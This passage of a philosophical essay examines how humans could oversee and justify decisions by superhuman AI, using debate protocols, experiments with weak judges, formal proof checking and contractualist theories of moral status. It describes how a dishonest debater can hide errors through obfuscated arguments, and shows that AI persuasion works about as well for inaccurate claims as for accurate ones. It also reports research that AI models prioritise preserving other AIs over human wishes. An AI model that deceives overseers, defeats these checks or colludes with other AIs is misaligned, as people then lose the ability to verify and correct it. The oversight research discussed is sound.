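Some claims are hard even to check. If a program that plays Go far better than any human recommends a move, a beginner can tell little about how good it is by looking at it, because that depends on every reply the opponent could make. Similarly, the claim that the AI had no better option than opening the gate depends on every other option. Irving and colleagues propose having an opponent help the judge. In Go, a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, the first copy answers, and they continue until the game ends and the beginner only has to count the score.

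After the flood, a second AI might object that the first should have released water two days earlier. The first replies that the forecast at that time put the chance of a flood at 3 per cent. The second says it was 30 per cent, which a farmer can check by looking up the forecast. This is only one small fact, but it can settle the dispute if both AIs were trying to win and chose their strongest points.

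### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues prove that such a judge can settle harder questions when the debaters have more turns. In their model, Alice argues that the answer to a question *q* is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. They take turns making statements, and then the judge H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, decides who has won.

| Who speaks | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
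|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(*q*) | P |
| Alice | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, the level above NP |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

The formula in the third row means that Alice can make some statement *x* such that the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer if both sides play optimally.

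The proof relies on the standard result that we can rewrite every problem in PSPACE as a formula like the one in the last row. The debate is then a game played on this formula, in which Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning strategy, and if it is false, Bob has one. The judge only has to evaluate H once, at the end.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many there are below 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, her total implies 76 in the upper half, where there are only 75, and Bob points to that half. Each round halves the range, so after ten rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. About 330 rounds would be enough for all the primes of up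 to 100 digits, which nobody could ever count one by one.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with human judges an analogy, and they discuss at length how it could fail. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a judge who is inclined to agree with a false opening statement may go on believing it whatever the other debater replies. The proposal also depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as something to test.

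Irving and colleagues also imagine a dispute about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to one small inference, such as that if two constructions are each unique, then whatever they jointly determine is unique too. A judge could perhaps approve that step without knowing what the constructions are. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they say experiments are needed to test whether people can judge such steps reliably.

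Chance causes a further problem for the flood forecast. Debaters can check a long simulation by repeatedly halving it, as they did with the primes, but only if nothing in it is random. If one hour in ten brings heavy rain, a dishonest debater could defend a forecast of 24 heavy hours in a row, because each hour is plausible on its own. If the hours were independent, the chance of the whole sequence would be one in 10²⁴.

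Even a perfect debate would only extend the judge's verdict on the final dispute to the larger question. That verdict is correct when the dispute is about whether a number is prime, but when it is about whether losing a house is worse than losing a year's income, the debate can be no better than the judge's answer.

### When the honest side cannot find the mistake

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by breaking an easy question into hundreds of hard ones, with a mistake hidden somewhere among them. The opponent may know that the argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has occurred in experiments.

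One earlier response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the advantage even if its computing time is limited. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that humans can judge, so they lose the benefit of focusing on one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that benefit by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim.

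Suppose Alice defends the flood with a thousand claims about soil and groundwater, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob would lose because he had to identify the false claim. Under the new rules, he can assign her claims low probabilities, and she loses if she cannot show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using roughly as much computation as the prover does. An honest prover can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. (They corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.) Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. If the estimator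 is 99 per cent sure of each step, the conclusion has a probability of only 37 per cent, and the prover would lose even if every step were correct.

This is probably the better kind of error for the farmers, because an AI that could defend flooding their land only with such a delicate argument would have to find a sturdier one or leave the gate shut. But a superhuman reasoner might have many delicate arguments that were correct, and humans who used this method would reject them all.

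### Experiments with weaker judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had the text, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked the quotations that were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

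Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no text from their judges. They recruited people without expertise in the relevant fields and asked them about scientific and technical developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and answered the same question before and after. (Across all their experiments with humans, 507 people took part.)

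| Judges | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Humans with one adviser, Carro and colleagues | 51% | 49% | – |
| Humans with a debate, Carro and colleagues | 41% | – | 58% |

The judges in the older experiment lacked information more than ability. Readers who have the story in front of them get at least 89 per cent of such questions right, so the debate mostly gave judges the passages they needed. But a farmer with all the AI's data still could not reason as it does. The newer experiment comes a little closer to her situation, and its result is less encouraging. Debate clearly helped, but 58 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

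Groups did better. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. People who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they gave only about a quarter of the judgments.

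Humans might also rely on AI judges that are weaker than the debaters. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Their judges could see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual puzzle, along with a stronger model's solution, so they lacked ability rather than information. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and made no difference in the other two. A single critique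 did almost as well as a full debate.

None of these debaters was a superhuman reasoner, so the experiments cannot show what would happen with an AI at 10,000. They do suggest that it matters whether anyone argues against the AI. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. An AI that explains its own decision to the farmers is like a single adviser, and it also has an interest in the answer. The farmers would therefore have good reason to want an independent AI to argue against it, and to keep checking what both of them said.

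*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers how someone could test a claim by questioning a single AI. She chooses what to check, the AI supplies the details, and she accepts its claim only after enough checks have succeeded. Suppose each check has at least an even chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. If she makes no mistakes, a false claim will pass five checks at most one time in 32. But people make mistakes, and every extra check gives her another chance to reject a true claim. If she carries out 95 per cent of the checks correctly and each mistake makes the check fail, a true claim will pass all five only 77 per cent of the time.

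The method works only for statements that are definitely true or false, and only where someone can guarantee how often a check would expose a false statement. The AI's claim that it opened the gate at ten past three could qualify if independent records existed. Nobody knows of a test with an even chance of exposing an unreasonable moral principle.

### Assurance without understanding

Mathematics has the most reliable checks, because a program can verify every step of a formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which researchers had given about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts came with versions in Lean, a language for writing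 proofs that a computer can check.

The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

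Once Lean has accepted a proof, people can be confident in the result even if none of them understands why it is true. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the informal one, because translation can change the meaning, a known weakness that Zhang and colleagues mention. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that some mathematicians have also asked whether the AI's solutions are clear enough for others to understand the reasoning and build on it.

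Now suppose the AI gave the farmers a formal proof that it had acted permissibly, and a program they trusted accepted every step. The proof would show that the conclusion followed from its premises. Those premises would include a principle about when it is permissible to flood a home and an assumption about how much losing a home matters. The farmers could accept every step and still reject the principle. Mathematicians rarely have this trouble, because they mostly agree on their axioms and can understand a theorem without being able to follow its proof.

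The farmers could do something similar if the AI separated the parts of its justification. They would need to understand the principle it acted on and how that principle would burden people in each position. They could accept the hydrology and the long calculations if a reliable check confirmed them, just as they accept that a bridge will hold. A reliable check can therefore replace understanding for much of a justification, including most of what makes a superhuman reasoner's arguments hard to follow.

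It could not do so for the moral claim itself, at least if the farmers are to count as participants. A certificate stating that they have no reasonable objection might be correct, but it would give them no argument to answer. Courts explain their decisions partly so that the losing side can see what it would have to contest on appeal. Someone given only the verdict might have been treated rightly, but she could only submit to it.

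### Assent as evidence

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the farmers could settle the matter by listening to the AI and saying whether they were satisfied. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people in total, compared AI models with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

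In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a human debater or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the topics, had weeks of notice and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI by about 21 pence.

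The AI's advantage came mainly from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they had heard was false.

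Suppose half of all proposed justifications are good, and a human official wins agreement for 80 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones. If people agree with her, the chance that her justification is good is 80 ÷ (80 + 40), or 67 per cent. An AI that won agreement for 95 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones would be far more convincing, but people's agreement would raise the chance only from 50 to 51 per cent. Rejection would still be useful evidence, since two thirds of the AI's justifications that people rejected would be bad.

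The average change of opinion in the study was modest, and most of it had gone ten months later. The topics were also disputed policies with no agreed right answer. The study therefore does not show that any AI can win agreement whatever the merits of its case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI models were less successful at arguing for falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth. But truth gave less of an advantage to AI persuaders than to human ones, and confidence was a poor defence because 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

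We don't yet know whether a superhuman reasoner could win agreement almost as easily for bad justifications as for good ones. If it could, we could learn very little from the farmers' agreement. The same is true of a jury's agreement when it hears only a brilliant prosecutor. The usual remedy is to let an equally capable defender speak. A second AI could take that role, but the remedy would fail if the two AIs had some reason to cooperate.

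However, Scanlon's test is whether people could reasonably reject a principle, not whether they actually agree to it. A farmer who is talked into giving up her house may still have had good reason to reject the principle used to justify taking it. Another farmer may reject every explanation without having a reasonable objection. An AI therefore cannot meet Scanlon's standard by being persuasive, though its persuasiveness can make people's agreement unreliable evidence of whether it has met the standard.

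### Generic reasons

As Marcos-Vidal and colleagues explain, Scanlon admits only generic reasons, which anyone in a similar position could give. One farmer may be sentimentally attached to a barn and another may hate farming and be secretly glad of the flood, but neither fact affects the test. Anyone with land behind a gate has a generic reason to want to keep their home, and that reason is equally strong whether they are eloquent, tongue-tied or asleep.

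This requires much less of humans. The farmers do not have to discover the best objection to the AI's principle or defend it against the AI's replies, so a farmer who loses the argument still has her objection. Someone else can state it for them, and the AI might do this better than they could. In the program that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe, the machine builds each person's objection from a general value that anyone could appeal to.

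Humans could object to a principle because they could not understand it. Suppose the AI opens floodgates according to a formula with 5,000 variables. People living behind the gates could not tell when their houses were at risk, so they could not plan for it. That is a generic reason against the formula, and a farmer can easily grasp it. This reason would carry less weight if the formula flooded each farm once in a thousand years and every simpler rule flooded it once in fifty years.

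But generic reasons would protect the farmers even if they had none of the five abilities, just as a trustee's objections protect a newborn child. If humans received only justifications that the AI had prepared on their behalf, they would be much like the child. The requirement that reasons be generic determines what would justify the flood, but not whether the farmers are taking part in justifying it.

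It also does not say who should judge which objections are reasonable. An AI that worked out both its own case and the farmers' might leave out an objection or underrate it without meaning to. The farmers don't need to reason as well as the AI to take part, but they must at least be able to add to the AI's list of objections, ask why it gave one of them so little weight, and check the answer independently.

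### Reasons that humans could not grasp

Suppose the AI had a reason for flooding the farms that no human could fully grasp. Whether that reason could justify the flood to the farmers depends on which part of it they cannot understand.

If the evidence is the only part people cannot follow, the reason can still justify the flood to them. They understand what it would mean for a city to drown, and a reliable check can assure them that the city would have drowned.

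The farmers might instead be unable to imagine the loss. Perhaps the AI has the kind of experience Schwitzgebel calls Z, and would have lost it if the gate had stayed shut. A neighbour who has been deaf from birth is in a similar position when others ask her to keep her machinery quiet at night. She can't know what the noise is like, but she can understand that it keeps them awake and that this matters to them. The farmers could understand that the AI would lose something it cared about, but they would find it much harder to judge how large the loss was. The deaf neighbour can ask many people who have no reason to exaggerate, while the farmers might have to rely on the AI's word or on other AIs with the same interest.

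The AI might also give a reason that does not concern a loss to anyone, such as that the flood made the universe better in a way the AI could not explain. Scanlon's test excludes this reason because it admits only personal ones. This restriction helps humans because every reason the test admits has the same form, namely that living under a principle would burden a certain kind of person. People can follow a reason of that form even when they have to take some of the details on trust.

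The hardest case is when the farmers understand every loss but not how the AI weighs them. The AI tells them that a home matters much less than humans suppose, for reasons no human could follow. If what people can reasonably reject depends on all the reasons there are, the AI might be right that the farmers could not reasonably reject its principle. The flood could then be justifiable to them even though they could never discover that it was. If what people can reasonably reject depends instead on the reasons they could come to appreciate with enough time and help, the AI would have failed to justify the flood to the farmers, however good its reasoning was.

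A contractualist has more reason to accept the second reading, because Scanlon values justification for the relation it makes possible between people, and the farmers could have no such relation with an AI whose reasons they could never appreciate. On this reading, some principles that would survive a perfect assessment would fail the test because of human limitations, but this should not often be a serious drawback. When the AI floods farmland to save a city, the people in the city have reasons to want to live, and any farmer can appreciate those. The two readings would give different verdicts only if every loss that humans could weigh favoured the farmers and a weighing they could not follow favoured the AI, and in that case the AI should leave the gate shut.

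## What humans would be owed if they could not take part

If the relative threshold is correct and humans fall below it, the AIs running the river owe justification only to one another. The farmers would then join the beings that already cannot take part in mutual justification, such as pigs, newborn children and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. People kill pigs for food but regard killing a newborn child as murder. So even if we knew that the farmers fell below the threshold, we would not know how the AIs may treat them.

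The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the highest moral status mainly as a very strong presumption against destroying a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. Most people give newborns this protection in full, although newborns cannot be held responsible for what they do. The farmers might keep it too if the reason for protecting newborns also applied to them.

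### Trustees and impersonal reasons

Elmore explains that Scanlon considers two ways of protecting a being that cannot assess reasons. One is to appoint a trustee, as for a newborn child. Anyone who acts on a principle the trustee could reasonably reject then wrongs the being itself. The other is to rely on the badness of the being's suffering, which Scanlon calls an impersonal reason. This kind of reason gives the being no claim of its own.

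Scanlon admits that we seem to owe guilt to a tortured animal itself, and that pets seem capable of affection, disappointment and even resentment. He therefore lets contractualists appoint trustees for animals if they wish. But he prefers to rely on impersonal reasons, apparently on two grounds. First, an animal's trustee could object only to pain, so having one would make little practical difference. Second, he thinks the moral status of animals differs significantly from that of all humans, including infants and people with disabilities.

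Impersonal reasons give animals limited protection. Someone who wants to help suffering animals can reasonably reject a principle that would forbid her to take their value into account, but not one that lets other people ignore it. The same would be true if the farmers were in the animals' place. An AI that cared about humans could reasonably reject a ban on rescuing the farmers from a flood, but not a principle that let other AIs leave them to drown. Those other AIs might deserve serious moral criticism for ignoring suffering, but they would have wronged neither the farmers nor the AI that cared.

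A trustee would also make much more difference to humans than Scanlon thinks one would make to animals. If only the farmers' pain counted, an AI could sedate them, flood the valley and let them wake up in comfortable flats. A trustee could object that the farmers had meant to stay, that they had promised the land to their children, and that people can't plan their lives without knowing where they will wake up.

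Scanlon does accept trustees for infants and for people whose disabilities will always prevent them from assessing reasons. Infants will normally develop the ability, so he does not regard them as a separate kind of creature. The others were still born to humans, and he thinks this gives us a strong reason to treat them as his theory requires us to treat other humans. Neither consideration would help the farmers. They are not going to grow into superhuman reasoners, and no superhuman reasoner gave birth to them. (Humans made the AIs, but Scanlon's reason applies to the offspring of participants and not to their makers.)

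Elmore agrees with the philosopher Matthew Talbert that Scanlon has not shown that this is more than prejudice in favour of our own species. Superhuman reasoners could make the same distinction. They might appoint a trustee for a defective copy of one of themselves that could not reason at all, but refuse one to a farmer who reasoned well by any human standard. She would be right to complain that they cared more about ancestry than about her, though someone could make much the same complaint to us on behalf of a pig.

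Talbert also observes that contractualism already treats ordinary adults as their own trustees, because it considers what they could reasonably reject if they were sufficiently thoughtful. If he is right, it would be arbitrary to refuse the farmers a trustee. They have interests and a point of view whether or not they can defend them against an AI.

Elmore himself bases our duties to animals on their capacity to form relationships with us. Humans have much of this capacity, and an AI that had worked with the farmers for years might have made them promises. But its affection alone would be weak protection. Scanlon imagines a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney to save your life. Such a friend values you only because he happens to like you, and he might stop. Similarly, many people love their dogs and eat pigs, although pigs are probably just as intelligent. Elmore avoids this problem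 by saying that the capacity for relationships is enough to create duties, so we have duties to pigs too. If the AIs accepted his view, they would have duties to all the farmers, not only their favourites.

### Who checks the trustee

Suppose a river runs low and ten AIs have to agree on how to share it. Nine represent AIs whose data centres need water for cooling, and the tenth is trustee for the farmers. The nine propose putting cooling first, so that in a dry year the farmers would lose 60 per cent of their crop and the data centres would lose nothing. The trustee proposes equal cuts, under which the farmers would lose 20 per cent and the data centres would run slowly for a week. It argues that losing most of a year's income is a heavier burden for a farmer than a week's delay is for any AI. If that is true, the farmers' objection defeats the nine's proposal, because the number of parties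 on each side doesn't matter under Scanlon's test.

If the trustee did this well, the farmers would get what they would have got by arguing brilliantly for themselves. But it could fail them without any ill will. It might underrate the loss of a harvest because AIs never go hungry, or be wrong about what a good life for a human is. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan discusses the common view that a chimpanzee is well off if it has a good life for a chimpanzee, even if the same life would be bad for a human. A trustee that thought about humans this way might decide that the farmers were well off as long as they were fed, housed and amused, and give up their land in exchange for that.

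The trustee might also favour its own kind. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) cites research suggesting that current AI models already prioritise preserving other AI models over what humans want. This is far from showing that a trustee would betray the farmers over water, but anyone choosing a trustee would want to know about it.

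A court can remove a guardian who manages a child's money, relatives can complain about her, and the child may one day ask what she did with the money. The farmers' trustee would face none of these checks unless someone set them up. The other nine AIs would understand its work but would gain from its mistakes. Humans would have good reason to supervise it, but we are supposing that they could not follow its arguments.

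Appointing more trustees would help only up to a point. Suppose each one has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a good objection. If they make their mistakes independently, two will both overlook it 1 per cent of the time, and three 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that all AIs share some bias that hides the objection from every one of them. The chance that *n* trustees all overlook it is then

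0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ,

which is 14.5 per cent for one trustee, about 6 per cent for two and 5.1 per cent for three. It never falls below 5 per cent, however many there are.

Humans could reduce the remaining risk by checking results instead of arguments. A farmer who cannot follow the negotiation can still tell that her well is dry. Complaints like hers could trigger a review, and humans could have the power to dismiss a trustee without proving wrongdoing. The other AIs would have to respect these arrangements, though, and might not. Also, the better humans were at supervising a trustee, the harder it would be to maintain that they could not take part in mutual justification and so needed one.

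### McMahan's argument from consistency

Humans might also appeal to the way they treat one another. McMahan considers conscious people who, since birth, have had no higher cognitive abilities or potential than the most intelligent animals. He observes that most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody in our society suggests killing one of these people for their organs, even to save several others. He thinks no one has shown how both judgments can be right. If psychological abilities protect us, the chimpanzee and the person should have similar protection. If being a member of the human species is enough to protect us, a human fetus should have the same protection as an adult, which most people with secular views deny.

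McMahan then brings in his supra-persons. On the invented scale, the chimpanzee and the person with severe cognitive limits score 10, and other humans score 100. Supra-persons exceed us by more than that 90-point gap, so they score more than 190. If the person at 10 has the same status as the rest of us despite that gap, we have a precedent for having the same status as supra-persons.

But the person at 10 would then also have the same status as supra-persons, who are more than 180 points higher. McMahan thinks that if a difference that large does not affect status, it is hard to see why one half as large should allow us to kill chimpanzees for their organs. The AI at 10,000 makes the difficulty greater still, because it is 9,990 points above the person at 10.

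Humans protect the people at 10 but use the chimpanzees, so an AI could find support in human practice for whichever conclusion it preferred. Humans could become consistent by lowering the status of the people at 10, but this would be terrible for those people and would strengthen the AI's case against everyone else. It would be better to stop treating animals as resources. McMahan supports part of this change, arguing that people who campaign for the rights of those with severe cognitive limits ought to accept the inconveniences of being vegetarian.

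Loyalty to our own species would not protect our moral status. McMahan points out that supra-persons might differ from us enough to count as a separate species, so if species mattered morally, they could use theirs to claim a higher status than ours. He also finds it odd that we might need a biologist to determine someone's moral status.

An argument from consistency works only on someone who holds the beliefs it relies on. Humans who protect the people at 10 could readily object to being excluded themselves, but an AI that had never thought those people deserved protection could exclude all of us without contradicting itself.

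The AI might also agree with McMahan's students. McMahan reports that when he asks them why killing one of them is more seriously wrong than killing a squirrel, they always mention abilities such as self-consciousness, planning and reasoning. He cannot remember any of them answering that they belong to the human species. He thinks they are right that higher abilities give us a higher status. Someone who believes in a fixed threshold can agree, but without one, the students' answer implies that the AI has a higher status than we do.

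### Children and potential

Adults protect children at least as strongly as they protect one another, and no child has to earn this protection by arguing for it. That seems a more hopeful precedent for the farmers, but part of the usual explanation for protecting children is that they will grow up. A baby at 5 on the scale may reach 100 in twenty years, while a farmer at 100 will stay at about 100. If the AIs require 4,000 for participation, she will never qualify.

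Perhaps technology could one day raise a farmer to 10,000. If this counted as potential, chimpanzees might have it too, since the same technology could perhaps raise them. The farmer also may not have much to gain personally. McMahan argues that how strong an individual's interest is in a future good depends partly on how closely her present mind is connected with the mind that will enjoy it. He infers that even an adult with severe cognitive limits would have only a weak interest in acquiring normal abilities, because the change would leave so little psychological continuity. He concedes that this is highly counterintuitive. But if he is right, the farmer would have a similarly weak interest in becoming a superhuman reasoner, and it would be strange to base her present standing on it.

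A human who could not take part might have a stronger claim based on her past than on her future. McMahan notes that people with irreversible dementia differ from animals in having once had higher abilities. Under a relative threshold, humans who were adults before the AIs arrived would once have been participants. The AIs might respect that past status, just as we often respect what someone with dementia wanted when she was well. Humans born later would not have this claim, because they would never have been participants.

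In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan also suggests that we regard dependence as a misfortune in an adult but not in a small child, because being dependent is part of being a small child. After a few generations of managing human affairs, AIs might come to see dependence as part of being human at any age. They could then look after humans kindly without ever thinking that something had gone wrong. Human parents are less likely to make this mistake with their children, because they were once children and may remember being ignored by adults, whereas no AI will remember having been human.

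### Equal status for all sentient beings

DeGrazia leans towards his Interests Model, on which every sentient being has the same moral status, but some are owed more because they have more interests or stronger ones. If we can save either a man or a dog, we should normally save the man, because he has more to lose.

The Interests Model would protect the farmers even if they could not reason at all. It would protect them best against an AI that felt nothing, since such an AI would presumably have no interests to weigh against theirs, however well it reasoned. DeGrazia also considers it an advantage that the model would not give a sentient being with superior abilities a higher status than ours.

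In a 2012 reply, Douglas is sympathetic to the Interests Model but does not think our dislike of the idea of superior beings with a higher status is a reason to accept it. He suggests that we dislike the idea because we do not want others to owe such beings more than they owe us. For instance, hospitals might rightly deny us the most basic treatments in order to provide sophisticated ones for them. The Interests Model does not rule this out. Douglas expects the superior beings DeGrazia describes to have many more interests than we do, and much stronger ones, so others would owe them substantially more even though their status was the same as ours.

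Suppose the strength of a being's claim is its status multiplied by what it has at stake, and that a farmer again stands to lose 40 good years and a superior being 400. If both have a status of 1, their claims are 40 and 400, and the hospital treats the superior being. Doubling that being's status would raise its claim to 800 but wouldn't change who gets treated.

Douglas considers the reply that a higher status would make a bad situation worse. It would in some cases. If the hospital could add claims together, ten farmers would match the superior being under the Interests Model, but it would take twenty if the being's status were doubled. A contractualist would not let the hospital add claims together, so for her the doubled status would make no difference whenever one farmer competes with one superior being that has so much more to lose.

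Douglas also objects to letting our wishes influence the theory. Our preference not to have beings above us is no evidence that there could not be any. DeGrazia wants an account of moral status that no one can credibly accuse of self-serving bias, and anyone who adopts the Interests Model partly because it keeps humans at the top invites that accusation. Douglas doesn't think we can easily answer it by saying that a gap in status would be bad from an impartial point of view. If superior beings had a higher status, some property of theirs would justify it, and it is unclear what would then be wrong with the gap. Even if the gap were bad, that would not make a theory that implies it incorrect.

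This is a good objection to one argument for the Interests Model, but there are other arguments for it. Under the model, a pain matters equally whoever feels it, which is an attractive view whether or not superior beings exist. Accepting the model also means giving up the human rank above animals, so it would be a strange choice for someone who only wanted to protect human privileges. The accusation of bias would be much fairer against people who ranked themselves above pigs and accepted the equality of all sentient beings only after superhuman reasoners arrived.

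Equal status of this kind would still not entitle the farmers to a justification. An AI could weigh their interests with perfect fairness and decide to flood their land without ever explaining why to them.

### How a superintelligence might regard humans

Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the natural assumption that persons from another planet would have much the same reasons to respect us as we would have to respect them. They doubt that it is safe to extend this assumption to artificial persons, whose nature might be so different from ours that we could not coexist peacefully in the same territory.

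The paper's subtitle is *The Shylock Syndrome*. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock protests against his treatment by pointing out that Jews bleed, laugh and die as Christians do. An AI that did none of these things might be unmoved by a similar speech from a farmer, but it could understand that her vulnerabilities mattered to her without sharing them, just as someone who has never had children can understand that losing a child is dreadful.

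Lawrence and colleagues give a reason to expect that humans and AIs would have difficulty living together, but that difficulty does not determine what they would owe each other. Suppose the AIs' machinery heated the valley so much that no human could live there. Either the machinery or the farmers would have to go. Whether the AIs could rightly drive the farmers out without offering them somewhere as good to live would depend on the farmers' moral standing, and the two sides' different natures would not settle that.

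Van Belle proposes eight principles that a sentient artificial superintelligence might hold, with his own confidence in each.

| Principle | What it amounts to | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | Treat inferior beings as you hope your superiors will treat you | High |
| Increasing morality | More sentient beings have stronger moral qualities | Low |
| Moral acuity | More sentient beings draw finer moral distinctions | High |
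| Diversity | Superior beings disagree about morality more than humans do | High |
| Insurance | Preserve other species in case something valuable is lost with them | High |
| Precaution | Protect beings that might be sentient | High |
| Bloodline | Give preference to parents, offspring and other relatives | Low |
| Gradualism | Give fewer rights and resources to less sentient species | High |

Van Belle says he has no empirical evidence for these principles and that his confidence levels are subjective. Even if all the principles he rates with high confidence were correct, we would still know little about what to expect. Precaution and gradualism together might give humans roughly the position animals have now, with some legal protection but a much weaker claim on resources. Diversity would make any single forecast unreliable, since in his view some superior beings might be far kinder than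 we can imagine and others far more malicious.

"Recurprocity", his blend of recursion and reciprocity, is the most interesting principle because it gives the AI a reason of its own to treat humans well. The AI expects to be overtaken by a more capable one, and hopes that its successor will treat it as it treated us. But this would work only if the successor knew how the AI had behaved and had some reason to follow its example. If all the AIs knew that the tenth in the line would be the last, the tenth would gain nothing by being kind to the ninth. Knowing this, the ninth would have nothing to gain by being kind to the eighth, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about where the line ended would help, because no AI could then be sure it was the last. Even so, the principle depends on a guess about what later AIs will do, and it hardly deserves high confidence.

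The insurance principle would protect humans only as a species. Van Belle suggests that AIs might be unable to reproduce some human experiences because they lack biological bodies, and might therefore want to keep us. A few thousand well-kept humans could be enough for that. The principle would give the AIs no reason to spare a particular farm, or to care which humans they kept.

Van Belle also thinks a superintelligence might judge humanity by its record. He rates humans highly for investing in AI and building its infrastructure, but poorly for the moral quality of the data they use and the purposes their systems serve. He recommends that we improve our behaviour, which we already have good reason to do. But the farmers did not choose the data or the purposes. If an AI cut their water because technology companies had behaved badly, it would be punishing them for what other people had done.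 An AI that could draw the finer moral distinctions Van Belle expects of superior beings ought not to do that.

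## What each answer implies for the orthogonality thesis

If a superintelligence could have any final goal at all, it could have one that required it to ignore the farmers. Some philosophers hope that reason itself rules this out. A contractualist version of their argument has three steps:

1. Any fully rational agent is committed to justifying its conduct to all participants in mutual justification.
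2. Humans are participants.
3. So a fully rational superintelligence is committed to justifying its conduct to humans.

(1) is the commitment premise and (2) is the membership premise. The conclusion follows from them, but it contradicts the orthogonality thesis only if great intelligence also brings full rationality and a fully rational agent acts on its commitments. The disagreement about thresholds concerns only the membership premise. The commitment premise needs a separate defence, which constitutivists have tried to give.

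### Korsgaard's route to the commitment premise

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers such a defence in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures of 1992 that appeared in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Her argument goes roughly like this:

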